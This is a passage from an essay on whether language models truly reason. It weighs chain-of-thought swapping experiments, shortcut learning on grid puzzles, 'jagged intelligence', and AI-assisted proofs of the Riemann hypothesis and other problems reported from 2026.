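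It would therefore be a double standard to say that Claude wasn't reasoning about 36 + 59 *because* it misdescribed its method. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, in *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense* (2026), thinks this kind of reply is bad logic. She argues that human and machine reports may look alike, but we have no solid reason to believe that similar processes produce them, so the imperfection of both doesn't make them equivalent. She adds that we have words such as "reasoning" partly because we can feel the difference between really thinking something through and going through the motions, an experience that judging only by outputs leaves out.

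Hullman's first point is correct: people and models can both misreport how they reached an answer without having reached it in the same way. This defeats the argument that models reason because their reports are as bad as ours. It doesn't affect the more modest defence, which says only that a false report doesn't prove the absence of reasoning. Her second point is harder to assess, because the feeling of having thought something through is itself a kind of self-report, and the shoppers presumably felt that they had judged the stockings on their merits. She told a reader that she wasn't asking people to stop using such words for machines, only drawing attention to what gets lost.

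### Swapping the written steps

A chain of thought differs from an explanation after the fact because it comes before the answer and could help produce it. The writing clearly matters in column subtraction on paper, since the final answer would usually change if someone secretly changed a digit halfway through. Researchers have tried similar interference with models.

According to Quanta Magazine, Subbarao Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task didn't get worse. The group also found that a model trained only on correct traces still sometimes wrote invalid steps on the way to a correct solution. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that rows of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. This suggests that extra tokens can help by giving the network more room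 to compute, whatever the tokens mean.

Kambhampati compares a model's intermediate text to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter. In his view, the model is doing "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Training on mathematics and code supplies many examples of what steps look like, and a model can combine these into a plausible result for something else to verify. He thinks the Apple puzzles showed how far a model can follow steps before it goes beyond what its training covered.

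The swapping experiments are a strong objection to reading every chain of thought as a record of reasoning, but they don't show that the text never matters. In the running-total task, a reasoning model has to keep track of a number that changes at every step, and it is hard to see how it could do this for 2,000 steps with irrelevant text in place of the totals. Whether the text matters may well depend on the task. The model may not use the text when it can find the answer without it, but in a long calculation it needs somewhere to put the intermediate results. So a critic who denies that a particular chain of thought is reasoning should change the steps in that chain and see whether the answer changes.

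People's written reasoning isn't always what produces their conclusions either, since they sometimes decide first and list the reasons later. But when people turn to paper for a calculation they can't do in their heads, they do use the written steps to reach the answer. Kambhampati's results show that we can't assume the same of a model just because it writes what look like intermediate steps.

### Shortcuts and jagged abilities

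Another possible difference is that people learn ideas that transfer to new situations, while models learn whatever works. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute tested this with visual puzzles in which the solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, finds the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers checked the answers and also asked for the rule. Quanta Magazine reports that the models did extremely well on the puzzles but could do so with "surface-level 'shortcuts'". People's rules captured the idea the designers intended considerably more often than the models' did.

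This is better evidence than a score, because a shortcut that fits the examples may fail on the next puzzle. But it depends on self-report, and a model might use one rule and write down another, as Claude did with addition. A person might do the same. To confirm that a model relies on a shortcut, researchers would have to build new puzzles where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers.

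In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Mitchell describes a network that classified skin lesions from photographs. It was highly accurate, but it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because doctors had more often photographed malignant lesions next to one. She also describes word problems with irrelevant details. In one, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 190. Several models did much worse when the problems contained details like this.

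AI researchers call this pattern "jagged intelligence". People who are good at one task are often good at similar ones, but a model may do very well on one task and fail on a similar one. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives examples from unfamiliar game-like environments. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a confident but wrong theory of how a game worked. GPT-5.5 was more likely to produce the right idea but then moved on without using it. In one game it described the mirror effect that mattered, then went on to consider Tetris and Frogger. At least two people without special training had solved each environment, although that shows little about people in general if many others tried and failed. Newer models have since outperformed these two.

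Human abilities are uneven too. Children in Recife did sums correctly when selling coconuts but failed the same sums on paper. Models' failures seem harder to predict, which is a good reason to test a model on the exact task one cares about, but a poor reason to deny that it ever reasons. If abilities are uneven, failing a problem about kiwis gives as little evidence about a model's other abilities as solving it would.

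### The proofs of 2026

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) describes how he found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the following day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

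These proofs settle one part of the dispute by showing that systems built on language models can produce a very long chain of valid steps. In the Apple experiments, models went wrong within 255 moves of a children's puzzle. A year and a half later, a model had helped write a proof in which every line had to be correct.

The proof's length also makes it very likely that the system found and repaired errors along the way, as a person does with a long calculation. Even a model with a one-in-a-million chance of making a mistake on each line would make about 17 mistakes in 17 million lines. But Lean, the proof checker, rejects an invalid step whether or not the model had any sense that something was wrong. The proof is therefore good evidence of fallback and correction with a tool, but weak evidence of monitoring by the model alone. Alpöge also contributed, and describes guiding the approach until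 "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

OpenAI's May 2026 proof in the unit distance problem may be a better test of what a model can do unaided. Bubeck indicated to Quanta Magazine that it came from the model's own chain of thought, without help from Lean, and said that anyone could read it. But OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models private. Outsiders therefore can't alter the steps to see whether the result changes, which would be the most direct test of Kambhampati's hypothesis.

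The proofs make that hypothesis harder to defend. No proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed for a model to retrieve. Kambhampati could answer that the model retrieved many fragments and combined them, and mathematicians also build new proofs largely from known techniques. But the new proofs don't seem to consist entirely of known techniques. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that OpenAI's proof of it introduces a completely new construction. If "approximate retrieval" can produce such a construction, the phrase no longer marks a clear contrast with reasoning. Defenders of the contrast would have to say what a retrieving system could not do.

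None of this bears on D1 as it applies to direct answers. A model that can write a proof over days may still use range rules and last digits when it has to complete "226 − 68 =" in one token, much as a mathematician recalls 7 × 4 without proving it. A proof also doesn't reveal the mechanism that produced it. Lean checks only the finished text, so it would certify the same proof whether the model reached it by luck, by a vast number of heuristics or by something more like an algorithm. Researchers have traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, but nobody has published a comparable account of how a model found even one important step in one of these proofs.
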